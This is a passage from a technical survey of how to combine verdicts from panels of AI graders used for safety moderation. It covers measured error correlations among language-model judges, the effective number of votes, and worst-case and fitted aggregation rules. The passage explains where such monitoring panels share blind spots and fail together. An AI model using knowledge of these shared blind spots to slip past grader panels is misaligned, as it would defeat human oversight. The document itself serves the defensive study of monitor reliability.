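The last column shows results for a simulated panel in which each grader keeps its own pattern of errors but errs independently of the others. The real panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points below the simulated one on the language-inference datasets and about 7 points below it on RewardBench, and it never clearly beat its best member.

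Agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it would be from independent graders. On MNLI, all nine graders were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent graders with the same accuracy would be wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items. An operator who accepts every unanimous verdict would therefore accept far more mistakes than they would expect if they assumed the graders were independent.

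Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature (which makes the models' output more random) hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Kohli compared the models with people by drawing ten human labels at random for each item. These simulated panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which implies error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. People's mistakes overlap less than the models' do, but this alone does not make people better graders, because nine people who each answered by tossing a coin would have nine effective votes even though their answers would contain no information about the items.

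### Common mistakes and difficult items

Graders' errors can be correlated because some items are harder than others. Suppose that half of all items are easy, with an error rate of 5% for every grader, and half are hard, with an error rate of 35%. Within each half, the graders' mistakes are independent. Each grader then errs on 20% of all items, and the correlation between two graders' errors is 0.14. Nine such graders have only 4.2 effective votes.

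These graders are independent given the label and the difficulty, but not given the label alone. The regret bounds and Bayes' formula require independence given the label alone, so for those purposes a shared response to difficulty counts as dependence. Conditioning on difficulty too is useful when the operator wants to know whether different models would help. Replacing one model with another does little if the items are hard for every model, but it may help if the current graders share a misconception.

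Kohli tried to separate the two by using disagreement among the 100 people as a measure of difficulty. The simulation in the table lets each grader's error rates vary between three levels of difficulty, which explains only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Using ten levels explains 13.5%. In another test, Kohli shuffled each grader's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes every link between graders except shared difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

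So human disagreement accounts for little of the dependence. But it is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model. A fine enough measure of difficulty would remove the dependence altogether, since a grader that always gives the same answer to the same item has no randomness left to correlate. Any estimate of dependence beyond difficulty is therefore relative to the chosen measure of difficulty.

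Wrong labels also inflate the correlation, because all the graders that judged a mislabelled item correctly appear to have made the same mistake. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that independent noise in a reference score adds the same amount to every variance and covariance of the graders' estimated errors, exactly as a shared error would. Their remedy is to obtain two reference scores with unrelated errors and compare the graders' errors measured against one with those measured against the other, which cancels out the noise.

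Doubtful labels explain part of Kohli's result. Of the 51 items that every grader got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

### What better rules could still extract

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel whose effective number of votes is about 2.2. This is true in the special case where the operator has no prior information about the quantity being estimated, and the graders' errors are normally distributed with equal variances and equal correlations. The differences between their reports then reveal nothing about the truth or about the error they share, so the average contains all the useful information. The effective number of votes measures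 the panel's information in this case, but in general it measures only the precision of a simple average.

Even with normal errors, unequal graders can do better than the formula suggests. Take two graders whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. Their average has a variance of 2.05, higher than the better grader's variance of 1. But subtracting 1/3 of the worse grader's report from 4/3 of the better grader's gives a variance of 0.8. The worse grader gets a negative weight because its report helps to estimate the better grader's error.

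Graders A and B show how much information can be lost by averaging probabilities. Define a grader's error as its report minus the state. A and B both report 0.5 on every violation, which is 0.5 too low, so their errors have a correlation of 0.56 even though their false alarms are unrelated. The formula for effective votes gives them 1.29. This is correct for their average, which has a squared loss of 0.039, equal to a single grader's 0.05 divided by 1.29. But combining the same two reports by Bayes' formula, with the correct base rate, gives a loss of 0.01. An average would need five independent graders to match that.

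*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of any such correlation may come from the outcomes being unpredictable. For example, two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has made a mistake.

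Votes can also contain more than their average does. Suppose three graders answer yes-or-no questions. All three are right on 70% of items, and two are wrong on the other 30%, with each pair wrong equally often. Each grader is then right 80% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.375, and together they have 1.7 effective votes. A majority vote is right on only 70% of items, but an operator who knew the pattern could always be right by siding with the minority whenever the graders disagreed.

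Real panels are unlikely to be so convenient, and the methods Kohli tested gained little. Weighting graders by their accuracy, or estimating their error rates from the votes alone, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the error correlations closed 20.6% of it on RewardBench, raising accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1%, but on AlphaNLI they lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%. These results show that the gains are hard to find with such methods, but the gains may still exist. Models that fit the dependence in more detail are another option.

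Pairwise correlations do not determine how well a majority vote works. The table compares two panels of graders. The first is from the example with easy and hard items. In the second, all graders fail together on 3.4% of items, and on the remaining items each grader errs independently with probability 17.2%.

| | Easy and hard items | Occasional common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each grader's error rate | 20% | 20% |
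| Correlation between two graders' errors | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Effective votes of nine graders | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Majority of nine wrong | 8.6% | 4.4% |
| Majority of 101 wrong | below 0.1% | 3.4% |

With nine graders, the panel with shared failures does better than the other panel, but adding graders can never remove those failures. In the other panel, each grader is right 65% of the time even on hard items, so the majority vote of a large panel is almost always right.

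Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

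No rule that picks one of the graders' answers can be right on an item where all of them are wrong, so an operator with labels should count these joint failures directly as well as computing correlations. For Kohli's panel on MNLI, they limit the accuracy of any such rule to 94.9%.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more often than random choice predicts. The measure is also useless for yes-or-no grading, because two graders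 that are both wrong always give the same answer.

The overlap directly affects grading. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with those of one model. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. For questions with more options, the measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to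 models that were more similar to them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

Both teams found that more capable models are more dependent on one another. In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even after accounting for models that shared a developer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

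Stronger graders may still make fewer mistakes in common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the identity

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. If both are 20% and the correlation is 0.3, both graders are wrong on 8.8% of items. If the error rates fall to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. There are fewer joint mistakes, but a second grader now misses 62% of the first one's errors instead of 44%.

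Measurements on 2026 models still show strong dependence. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reworded versions of financial questions. On 159 questions, each model kept giving wrong answers with little variation, when independence would predict about 45 such questions. The baseline of 45 does not adjust for question difficulty, which probably accounts for some of the excess.

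*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the best evidence on open-ended grading. It compares human verdicts with those of four models that graded essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. One of them, Jev, returns only probabilities, without reasoning, so one might expect its mistakes to differ from those of the other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

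On Jev's 84 most confident errors across seven sets of texts, these three models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that verdict on other items with the same criterion and the same correct answer. Many of these items had divided the human raters, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. But agreement also exceeded the expected rate across all of Jev's errors, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets. The graders' median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader.

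The data include health advice from chatbots, the closest of these tasks to safety grading. On that task, the three language models repeated 44.4% of the confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second probability-only grader, compared with an expected 24.8%.

Rao and Callison-Burch found no sign that dependence rises further with a model's price. When they replaced the three language models with more expensive ones from the same companies, the replacements repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. Two of the three replacements were older than the models they replaced, so this is a weak test of the trend that Kim and Goel reported.

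Choosing graders from different companies helps only slightly. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models by fitting simple classifiers to their internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type that share did not fall.

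The format of the answer may matter more. Josef Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. Every model got ten of the same questions wrong without options, but there were no questions that all of them got wrong with options. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but the result suggests that dependence measured on multiple-choice tests may not carry over to open-ended work.

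### What an operator can learn without labels

Graders' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. If every grader overrates long responses by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if long responses really were that much better. An operator without labels can still prove that some errors exist, or detect that some graders depend on each other more than others do.

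Counting disagreements is the simplest way to prove that at least one grader falls short of a given accuracy. If two graders disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no items, at least one of them is wrong on each of the 30, so they cannot both be 90% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to more than two possible answers by checking every possible count of correct answers. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders judged 25 comparisons of chatbot responses, and their verdicts proved that they could not both be more than 50% accurate on every type of answer. The method never raises a false alarm, but it does not identify the weaker grader, and it raises no alarm when the graders agree.

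Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of the mistakes that graders share. They ask each grader about a claim and its opposite separately, for example "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". One of the two claims must be false, so two graders that accept both have made the same mistake. How often this happens is a lower bound on how often they err together. An operator could do the same by asking whether a response breaks a rule and, separately, whether it complies with it.

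In tests on three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two graders both accepted were false. Without using labels, this check could establish lower bounds of 2% to 11% on that share. It misses every case in which both graders consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it cannot prove that joint errors are rare.

With four or more graders, the covariances between their reports provide another check. Conditionally independent graders vary together only because they all respond to the state. The covariance between graders $i$ and $j$ is then

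$$c_{ij} = \mu(1-\mu)\,d_i d_j,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between grader $i$'s average report on violations and on harmless items. It follows that $c_{12}c_{34} = c_{13}c_{24} = c_{14}c_{23}$, and the operator can check these equalities without knowing any of the states. For four graders like A that vote "violation" whenever they report 0.5, every covariance between votes is 0.071. If two of them were copies of each other, the covariance between those two would be 0.16 and the products would no longer match.

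This test detects only uneven dependence. Four graders that all depend on one another equally will pass it. Four graders that read the same misleading cue will also pass, because the cue then takes the place of the state in the formula.

Asking one grader the same question in several ways is a weaker check, but it still helps find doubtful answers. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 34% of answers were wrong when the model's responses varied a lot between versions of a question, compared with 6% when they were consistent. But most answers were consistent, so that group still contained 60% of all the mistakes. For more than three quarters of those mistakes, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

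## Choosing a rule when the correlation is unknown

An operator can know how accurate each grader is without knowing how the graders' mistakes coincide. This happens when different teams have tested the graders on different labelled items, or when each developer publishes results only for its own model. Together with the base rate, such tests show how often each grader gives each report on violations and on harmless responses. They do not show how often two graders err on the same response, which takes labelled items that all the graders have judged. An operator without such items can look for the rule that does best under the worst possible correlation, but there are several ways to define "best". (The worked numbers below are original calculations unless a source is named.)

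### Payoff, regret and ratio

Suppose the operator of graders A and B can send responses to a human reviewer. Sending a violation gains 4 points and sending a harmless response loses 6, so sending a response raises the expected score only if the probability of a violation is above 0.6. The operator knows the 10% base rate and each grader's record. A report of 0 still rules out a violation, so the only difficult case is when both graders report 0.5. Out of 1,000 responses, this group contains all 100 violations and between 0 and 100 harmless responses, depending on how many false alarms the graders share.

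| Overlap of false alarms | Send nothing | Send if both report 0.5 | Best choice if the overlap is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Unrelated false alarms | 0 | 333 | 333 |
| Complete | 0 | −200 | 0 |

*Worst-case payoff* is the lowest number in a rule's column. It is 0 for sending nothing and −200 for sending the doubtful responses, so by this standard the operator should send nothing. *Regret* is the largest gap between a rule's column and the last column. It is 400 for sending nothing and 200 for sending the doubtful responses, so by this standard sending them is better. Sending a random two thirds of them lowers the regret further, to 133.

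The *ratio* criterion ranks rules by the share of the best available payoff they guarantee. Sending nothing earns none of the 400 points available in the top row. Sending the doubtful responses guarantees no positive share either, because it loses 200 points in the bottom row, where the best available payoff is 0. A ratio has no units, which makes it convenient for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but it gives little information about the size of the losses.

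### The best single grader

An operator who wants the highest worst-case payoff should often ignore most of the graders. With two states and two actions, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that no rule guarantees a higher payoff than the best single source does.

In one example, a health agency must decide which patients to treat. Half have Covid and half have flu. Treatment has a value of 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. The agency knows how common each of two symptoms is in each disease, but nobody has studied the symptoms together.

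| Symptom | Covid patients | Flu patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | 90% | 50% |
| Fever | 50% | 90% |

Treating everyone with a cough gives an average payoff of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20), or 8.5. Treating everyone without a fever gives ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20), or 6.5. Each of these rules uses only one symptom, so its payoff does not depend on the correlation between symptoms.

To see why no rule can guarantee more than 8.5, suppose that every patient without a fever has a cough. The patients then fall into three groups:

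| Symptoms | Covid patients | Flu patients | Payoff from treating the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, no fever | 50% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Cough and fever | 40% | 40% | 2 |
| Fever, no cough | 10% | 50% | −3.5 |

Someone who knew all of this would treat the first two groups, which are the patients with a cough, and earn 8.5. Nobody can earn more under this correlation, so no rule can guarantee more than 8.5.

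The general proof describes each rule by two numbers, the share of violations it flags and the share of harmless responses it flags. Each rule is then a point in the unit square.

1. The rules that use only one grader form a convex region, because the operator can randomize between any two of them.
2. The panel's pooled evidence includes each grader's evidence, so the region for the whole panel contains every grader's region and all mixtures of their points.
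3. When there are two states, some correlation makes the panel's region exactly this large and no larger.
4. The expected payoff is linear in the two numbers, so it is highest at a corner of the region. Every corner belongs to the region of a single grader.

De Oliveira and colleagues show that if one grader is strictly the best and every signal can occur in both states, any rule that uses the other graders has a strictly lower guarantee than using that grader alone.

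The best grader depends on the costs, so overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing one. If treating a flu patient cost 50 instead of 20, the guarantee would be 1 for the cough rule and 5 for the fever rule. The operator needs each grader's hit rate and false alarm rate, the base rate, and the cost of each kind of mistake.

In this model the operator sees the sources' raw evidence, whereas a panel of AI graders returns probabilities or verdicts. De Oliveira and colleagues show that the guarantee is the same if the operator sees only probabilities, and that with two states it is the same even if each grader only recommends an action. With three or more states, such as harmless, minor and serious, recommendations can lose information. In one of their examples, the operator can guarantee a payoff of 2 with the raw evidence but only 1.1 with the recommendations.

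The result also holds if the operator is unsure of each grader's accuracy. Operators then compare the graders by the lowest payoff consistent with what they know about each one. A grader that scored well on 50 test items may rank below one that scored slightly lower on 5,000.

Knowing why graders are correlated may not help. An operator might believe that the graders' reports are related only because they all derive from one common source. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that this belief does not rule out any pattern of correlation, because the common source could contain every grader's complete signal. It does help to know how some of the graders behave jointly. If the operator has tested A and B together but C only separately, A and B count as one source, and the operator chooses between that pair and C.

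### More than two actions

Now suppose the agency also has a flu treatment, with a payoff of 30 for a flu patient and −20 for a Covid patient. It can give either treatment, both or neither. Using one symptom for both decisions guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15, while using cough for the Covid decision and fever for the flu decision guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17. The second rule does better because it uses the best symptom for each decision, and the two guarantees add up whatever the correlation between the symptoms.

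The same reasoning applies to actions on a scale, such as allowing a response, sending it for review or blocking it. De Oliveira and colleagues divide such a problem into steps between neighbouring actions. In their example, a mild treatment has a payoff of 0 for either disease, a medium one has a payoff of 30 for Covid and −20 for flu, and a strong one has a payoff of 50 for Covid and −50 for flu.

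Moving from the mild to the medium treatment gains 30 for a Covid patient and loses 20 for a flu patient, so cough is the better guide for that step. Moving from medium to strong gains another 20 for a Covid patient and loses another 30 for a flu patient. Mistakes with flu patients therefore do relatively more harm at this step, so fever is the better guide. A patient with a cough and no fever gets the strong treatment, and one with a fever and no cough gets the mild one. Patients with both symptoms or neither get the medium treatment. This rule guarantees 12, whereas the best rule based on one symptom guarantees 10.

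With two states, a decision between $m$ actions never needs more than $m-1$ sources, however many are available. A moderation system with three actions therefore needs at most two graders under this criterion, and those two should be specialists, each the best at a different step. The operator can drop a grader that is second best at every step. De Oliveira and colleagues show that this can be true even of the grader the operator would choose if limited to one.

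With two states, one of the optimal worst-case rules also respects unanimity, in that it never chooses an action outside the range of the graders' recommendations. Bayes' formula for independent graders can choose an action outside that range. In the reviewer example, A and B each report 0.5, and either report alone is a reason not to send the response, but the formula gives 0.9 and would send it.

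### Many equally accurate graders

*A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that picks one grader at random and follows its vote. If 30% of the panel votes "violation", the rule answers "violation" with probability 0.3. If all the graders are equally accurate, each is tied for best, so the rule is right exactly as often as the best grader, whatever the correlation between them.

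A majority vote can do worse than a single grader. Suppose ten graders are each right on 80% of violations and 80% of harmless responses. On two thirds of items all ten are right, and on the other third only four are. Each grader is right 80% of the time, but the majority is right on only 67% of items. Someone who knew the pattern would always be right, because ten or four votes for "violation" would mean a violation, and none or six would mean a harmless response. The regret, measured here in the share of correct answers, is at least 0.33 for a majority vote and exactly 0.20 for the random-expert rule.

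Arieli and colleagues prove that when the panel is large enough and the operator sees only the number of votes for each answer, the random-expert rule is the only optimal rule under all three criteria. Its regret equals one grader's error rate. This is because a large panel lets an adversary choose a pattern like the one above, in which someone who knows the pattern can always work out the answer from the vote count.

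For a panel of $n$ graders, the regret result requires each grader to vote "violation" on at least $1/n$ of harmless responses and to miss at least $1/n$ of violations. Nine graders meet this condition only if each has a false alarm rate and a miss rate of at least 11%. If the false alarm rate is 2%, the panel must have at least 50 members.

Better rules can exist for small panels. Suppose half of all responses are violations, and each of two graders flags 60% of violations and 10% of harmless responses. A vote for "violation" is then more reliable than a vote for "harmless". The formulas of Arieli and colleagues give an optimal rule that answers "violation" in 80% of the cases where the graders disagree. Its regret is 0.08, compared with 0.20 for following one grader at random.

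An operator who can see which grader cast which vote does not need to randomize. Always following the same grader is right as often as randomizing, has the same regret guarantee in a large panel, and does not require running the others.

### Averaging and extremizing under diminishing returns

The results so far allow any correlation, including those in which graders' evidence is useful only in combination. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with their condition of projective substitutes, a form of diminishing returns. If $Y_G$ is the forecast that a group $G$ of experts would make from its pooled evidence, the condition is that for all groups $G$ and $H$ and every expert $i$,

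$$E\big[(Y_H - E[Y_H\mid G])^2\big] \ \ge\ E\big[(Y_{H\cup i} - E[Y_{H\cup i}\mid G\cup i])^2\big].$$

The left side is $G$'s error in predicting $H$'s forecast, and the right side is the same error after both groups have learned expert $i$'s evidence.

Neyman and Roughgarden score a rule by its share of the attainable improvement. If $L_0$ is the squared loss from always answering the base rate, $L_f$ the loss of the rule and $L^*$ the loss of the omniscient benchmark, the share is

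$$\frac{L_0 - L_f}{L_0 - L^*}.$$

The table gives the shares they guarantee for three rules, with the extremizing factor calculated from their formula.

| Experts | One at random | Average | Average, extremized | Extremizing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 1.58 |

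The figures for a random expert hold with only a weaker form of diminishing returns, in which an expert's evidence never adds more to a large group than to a smaller group within it. The $k$ experts' separate improvements then sum to at least the pooled improvement, so their average is at least $1/k$ of it.

Averaging does better because the squared error of the average always equals the average squared error of the experts minus a term that grows with their disagreement. Under projective substitutes, experts whose forecasts are close together must already be fairly accurate. Less accurate experts must disagree more, so averaging removes more of their error.

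Extremizing requires the base rate $\mu$. With $\bar{x}$ as the average report, the output is

$$f = \mu + d\,(\bar{x}-\mu).$$

A factor of $d=1$ gives the plain average, and a larger factor moves the result further from the base rate. Each expert has only part of the evidence, so if several have moved up from the base rate for different reasons, those reasons together justify a larger move than the plain average.

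If the graders have moved for the same reason, their average is already right. Neyman and Roughgarden use two extreme cases to show that no fixed factor for multiplying the average suits both. Seven experts forecast the sum of seven numbers, each with a mean of zero. In one case the numbers are independent and each expert sees and reports a different one, so the average is one seventh of the sum and the right factor is 7. In the other case all seven numbers are the same, so every expert knows the exact sum and the right factor is 1. The best compromise is 1.75, which obtains 44% of the attainable improvement in each case. For $k$ experts the compromise is $2k/(k+1)$, which stays below 2 however large the panel is.

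Conditionally independent graders can violate projective substitutes, as A and B do when their false alarms are unrelated. A can then predict B's report with a mean squared error of 0.032. Adding A's evidence to B's gives the benchmark, which A can predict only with a larger error of 0.040. The average obtains 64% of the attainable improvement, less than the 70.6% that the theorem would guarantee if the condition held.

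### A limit on the correlation

Another option is to consider only correlations up to a certain strength. Levy and Razin (2020), in *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures*, set the limit with a number $a \ge 1$. In each state, any combination of signals may be at most $a$ times as likely as it would be under independence, and at least $1/a$ times as likely:

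$$\frac1a \ \le\ \frac{P(s_1,\dots,s_n\mid\omega)}{P(s_1\mid\omega)\cdots P(s_n\mid\omega)} \ \le\ a.$$

The graders are conditionally independent when $a=1$. Let $r$ be the odds from Bayes' formula for independent graders. Levy and Razin prove that the possible combined odds run from $r/a^2$ to $a^2r$. The factor is squared because correlation can make the same set of signals more likely in one state and less likely in the other. To calculate this range, the operator needs only the reports, the base rate and a value for $a$.

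When A and B both report 0.5, $r$ is 9. With $a=2$, the combined probability lies between 0.69 and 0.97, and with $a=3$ it lies between 0.50 and 0.99. A cautious operator acts on the less favourable end of the range. In the reviewer example, this operator would send the response if $a$ is below 2.4, which keeps the lowest possible probability above 0.6.

This method works less well as the panel grows, because a fixed limit has less effect. If nine graders like A all report 0.5, Bayes' formula gives odds of 43 million to one, and even $a=10$ only lowers them to 430,000 to one. If the nine graders are copies, the right odds are 1 to 1, which would require an $a$ of more than 6,500. Levy and Razin find the same effect in the rating of securities built from many mortgages. As the number of mortgages grows, a rating depends almost entirely on the calculation that assumes independence, even if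 the analyst has considered other correlations.

Levy and Razin's operator selects the worst correlation after the reports are in, so the correlation may differ from item to item. De Oliveira and colleagues require the same correlation to hold for all items. Their approach is suitable for a rule that will grade thousands of responses, while Levy and Razin's is better suited to a single important decision.

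### What caution costs

Worst-case rules can waste evidence. In the reviewer example, following the best single grader means sending nothing, which gives up 333 points per 1,000 responses if the false alarms are unrelated. Someone who follows only one of the two rain forecasters that Guo and colleagues describe also wastes evidence.

But assuming the wrong correlation can give a worse result than ignoring the other graders. If cough and fever were independent within each disease, the best rule would be to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough. This would earn 8.75, which is 0.25 more than the cough rule. Under the worst correlation, the same rule earns 7.5, which is 1 less than the cough rule. Levy and Razin quote the election forecaster Nate Silver, who calculated that treating polling errors in different states as independent would have given Hillary Clinton a 99.8% chance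 of winning the 2016 US presidential race.

Balasubramanian and colleagues show that rules which assume conditional independence can remain worse than the best rule no matter how many graders are added. If the graders share a failure mode, such rules also become overconfident, because they count the same mistake several times.

The table compares the shares of the attainable improvement for A and B. Extremized outputs below 0 count as 0.

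| Rule | Unrelated false alarms | B is a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 50% | 100% |
| Average | 64% | 100% |
| Average, extremized by 1.29 | 70% | 93% |
| Log-odds rule with $\alpha = 0.5168$ | 78% | 100% |
| Bayes' formula with the known base rate | 100% | 20% |

For this pair, the log-odds rule does at least as well as averaging, extremizing or following one grader in both columns, and it does not use the base rate. Only Bayes' formula does better when the false alarms are unrelated, and it loses far more when they are related. An operator who trusts both graders' probabilities can therefore be cautious without ignoring either grader. The case for following a single grader is stronger in larger panels, where the operator has no comparable guarantee. Some evidence also supports it, since the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did not clearly beat its best member.

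The worst case may also be easy to rule out. The operator in the reviewer example can count, without labels, how often both graders report 0.5. This happens on about 111 of 1,000 responses if the false alarms are unrelated, and on 200 if B is a copy of A. Sending the doubtful responses is worthwhile as long as the count is below 167. If each grader caught only 80 of the 100 violations, the number caught by both would be between 60 and 80, so the count would still determine the number of joint false alarms to within 20.

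Such counts are most informative when violations are rare, because most of the overlap must then come from harmless responses. But Neyman and Roughgarden prove that knowing how often each pair of reports occurs cannot improve the guarantee of 0.760 for two experts, although their proof uses quantities that can take more than two values. At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues show that if two graders are nested, knowing how often each of them gives each report is enough to identify the better-informed one, and following it has zero regret.

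| What the operator knows | Rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reports of two Bayesian graders, which are nested or conditionally independent, perhaps with some shared evidence | Log-odds rule with $\alpha = 0.5168$ | Regret of at most 0.0226 |
| The base rate, and that the graders are Bayesian and conditionally independent | Bayes' formula | Zero regret |
| How often each of two nested graders gives each report | Follow the better-informed grader | Zero regret |
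| The base rate, each grader's hit and false alarm rates, and the costs of mistakes, for a choice between two actions | Best single grader | That grader's expected payoff, under any correlation |
| The same, for three or more ordered actions | Best grader for each step between neighbouring actions | The sum of the best payoffs for each step |
| That a large panel's graders are equally accurate | Any one grader, fixed or random | That grader's accuracy, under any correlation |
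| That the graders' evidence satisfies projective substitutes | Average | 71% of the attainable improvement for two graders, 25% for seven |
| The same, and the base rate | Average, extremized by 1.29 for two graders or 1.58 for seven | 76% for two graders, 31% for seven |
| The base rate and a limit $a$ on the correlation | Bayes' formula, with the odds moved by a factor of $a^2$ in the cautious direction | Covers every correlation within the limit |

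## Fitting a combining rule from labelled items

A few hundred labelled items can settle most of what the worst-case rules have to leave open. For graders A and B, the operator needs only one number: the share of violations among responses with two reports of 0.5. Suppose the operator labels 200 random responses and uses the share they find. If the false alarms are unrelated, about 22 of the 200 have two reports of 0.5, and the resulting rule has an average extra loss of about 0.0005. The log-odds rule loses 0.018. If B is a copy of A, the fitted rule loses about 0.001 and the log-odds rule loses nothing, so the labels cost a little there. (Worked figures are original calculations unless a source is named.)

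The fitted rule is a lookup table with one entry for each combination of reports. A table can represent any pattern of dependence, but each entry must be estimated from its own data. An entry estimated from $k$ items has a mean squared error of $q(1-q)/k$, where $q$ is the true share of violations for that combination. With $N$ labels and $C$ combinations, these errors add at most about $C/(4N)$ to the loss.

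| Panel | Combinations of reports | Labels that keep the extra loss near 0.01 at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 graders that vote yes or no | 4 | 100 |
| 5 graders that vote yes or no | 32 | 800 |
| 9 graders that vote yes or no | 512 | 12,800 |
| 5 graders that report one of ten probabilities | 100,000 | 2.5 million |

Real panels need fewer labels than this because many combinations never occur and $q(1-q)$ is small where the answer is clear, but the number needed still grows steeply with panel size.

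### How many labels any method needs

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, prove that no method avoids this growth if the graders can depend on one another in any way. In their model, $n$ Bayesian experts each have $m$ possible signals, and the operator sees past reports together with the true answers. Let $T$ be the number of items needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule's squared loss with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then

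$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{m^{n-2}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)\ \le\ T\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{m^{n}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ omit constant factors, so the formula gives a rate of growth, not an exact count. For five graders with ten possible reports each and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the main terms are 100,000 on the left and a billion on the right. Adding another grader multiplies both by ten, or by two if the graders only vote yes or no.

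The lower bound comes from a case in which half of all items are violations. On harmless items, every combination of signals is equally likely. On violations, the combinations follow an unknown distribution $D$, although the operator knows how often each grader gives each report. The right output for a combination $s$ is then

$$\frac{D(s)}{m^{-n}+D(s)}.$$

One could recover $D$ from the outputs of a good combining rule, so finding such a rule is as hard as learning $D$, which takes at least on the order of $m^{n-2}/\varepsilon$ items.

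If the graders are conditionally independent, the number of labelled items needed does not depend on the number of graders. It lies between $\Omega(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\delta)$ and $O(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta})$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the main terms are 100 and 10,000. The operator only has to fit the base rate in Bayes' formula, and can choose the value that gives the lowest squared loss on the labelled items.

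This is compatible with the earlier finding that the number of labels grows with the square of $n-1$, because that calculation required accurate odds on every item, whereas Lin and Chen require only a small average loss. An error in the base rate rarely matters when many graders have strong evidence. If their evidence is weak, their reports all lie close to the base rate and help to estimate it.

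For intermediate dependence, where each expert sees a different subset of independent signals, Lin and Chen use the work of Babichenko and Garber to derive an upper bound of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Their benchmark throughout is the best rule that uses only the reports, which is weaker than the omniscient benchmark, so no number of labels will recover evidence that the reports leave out.

### Dawid and Skene's error rates

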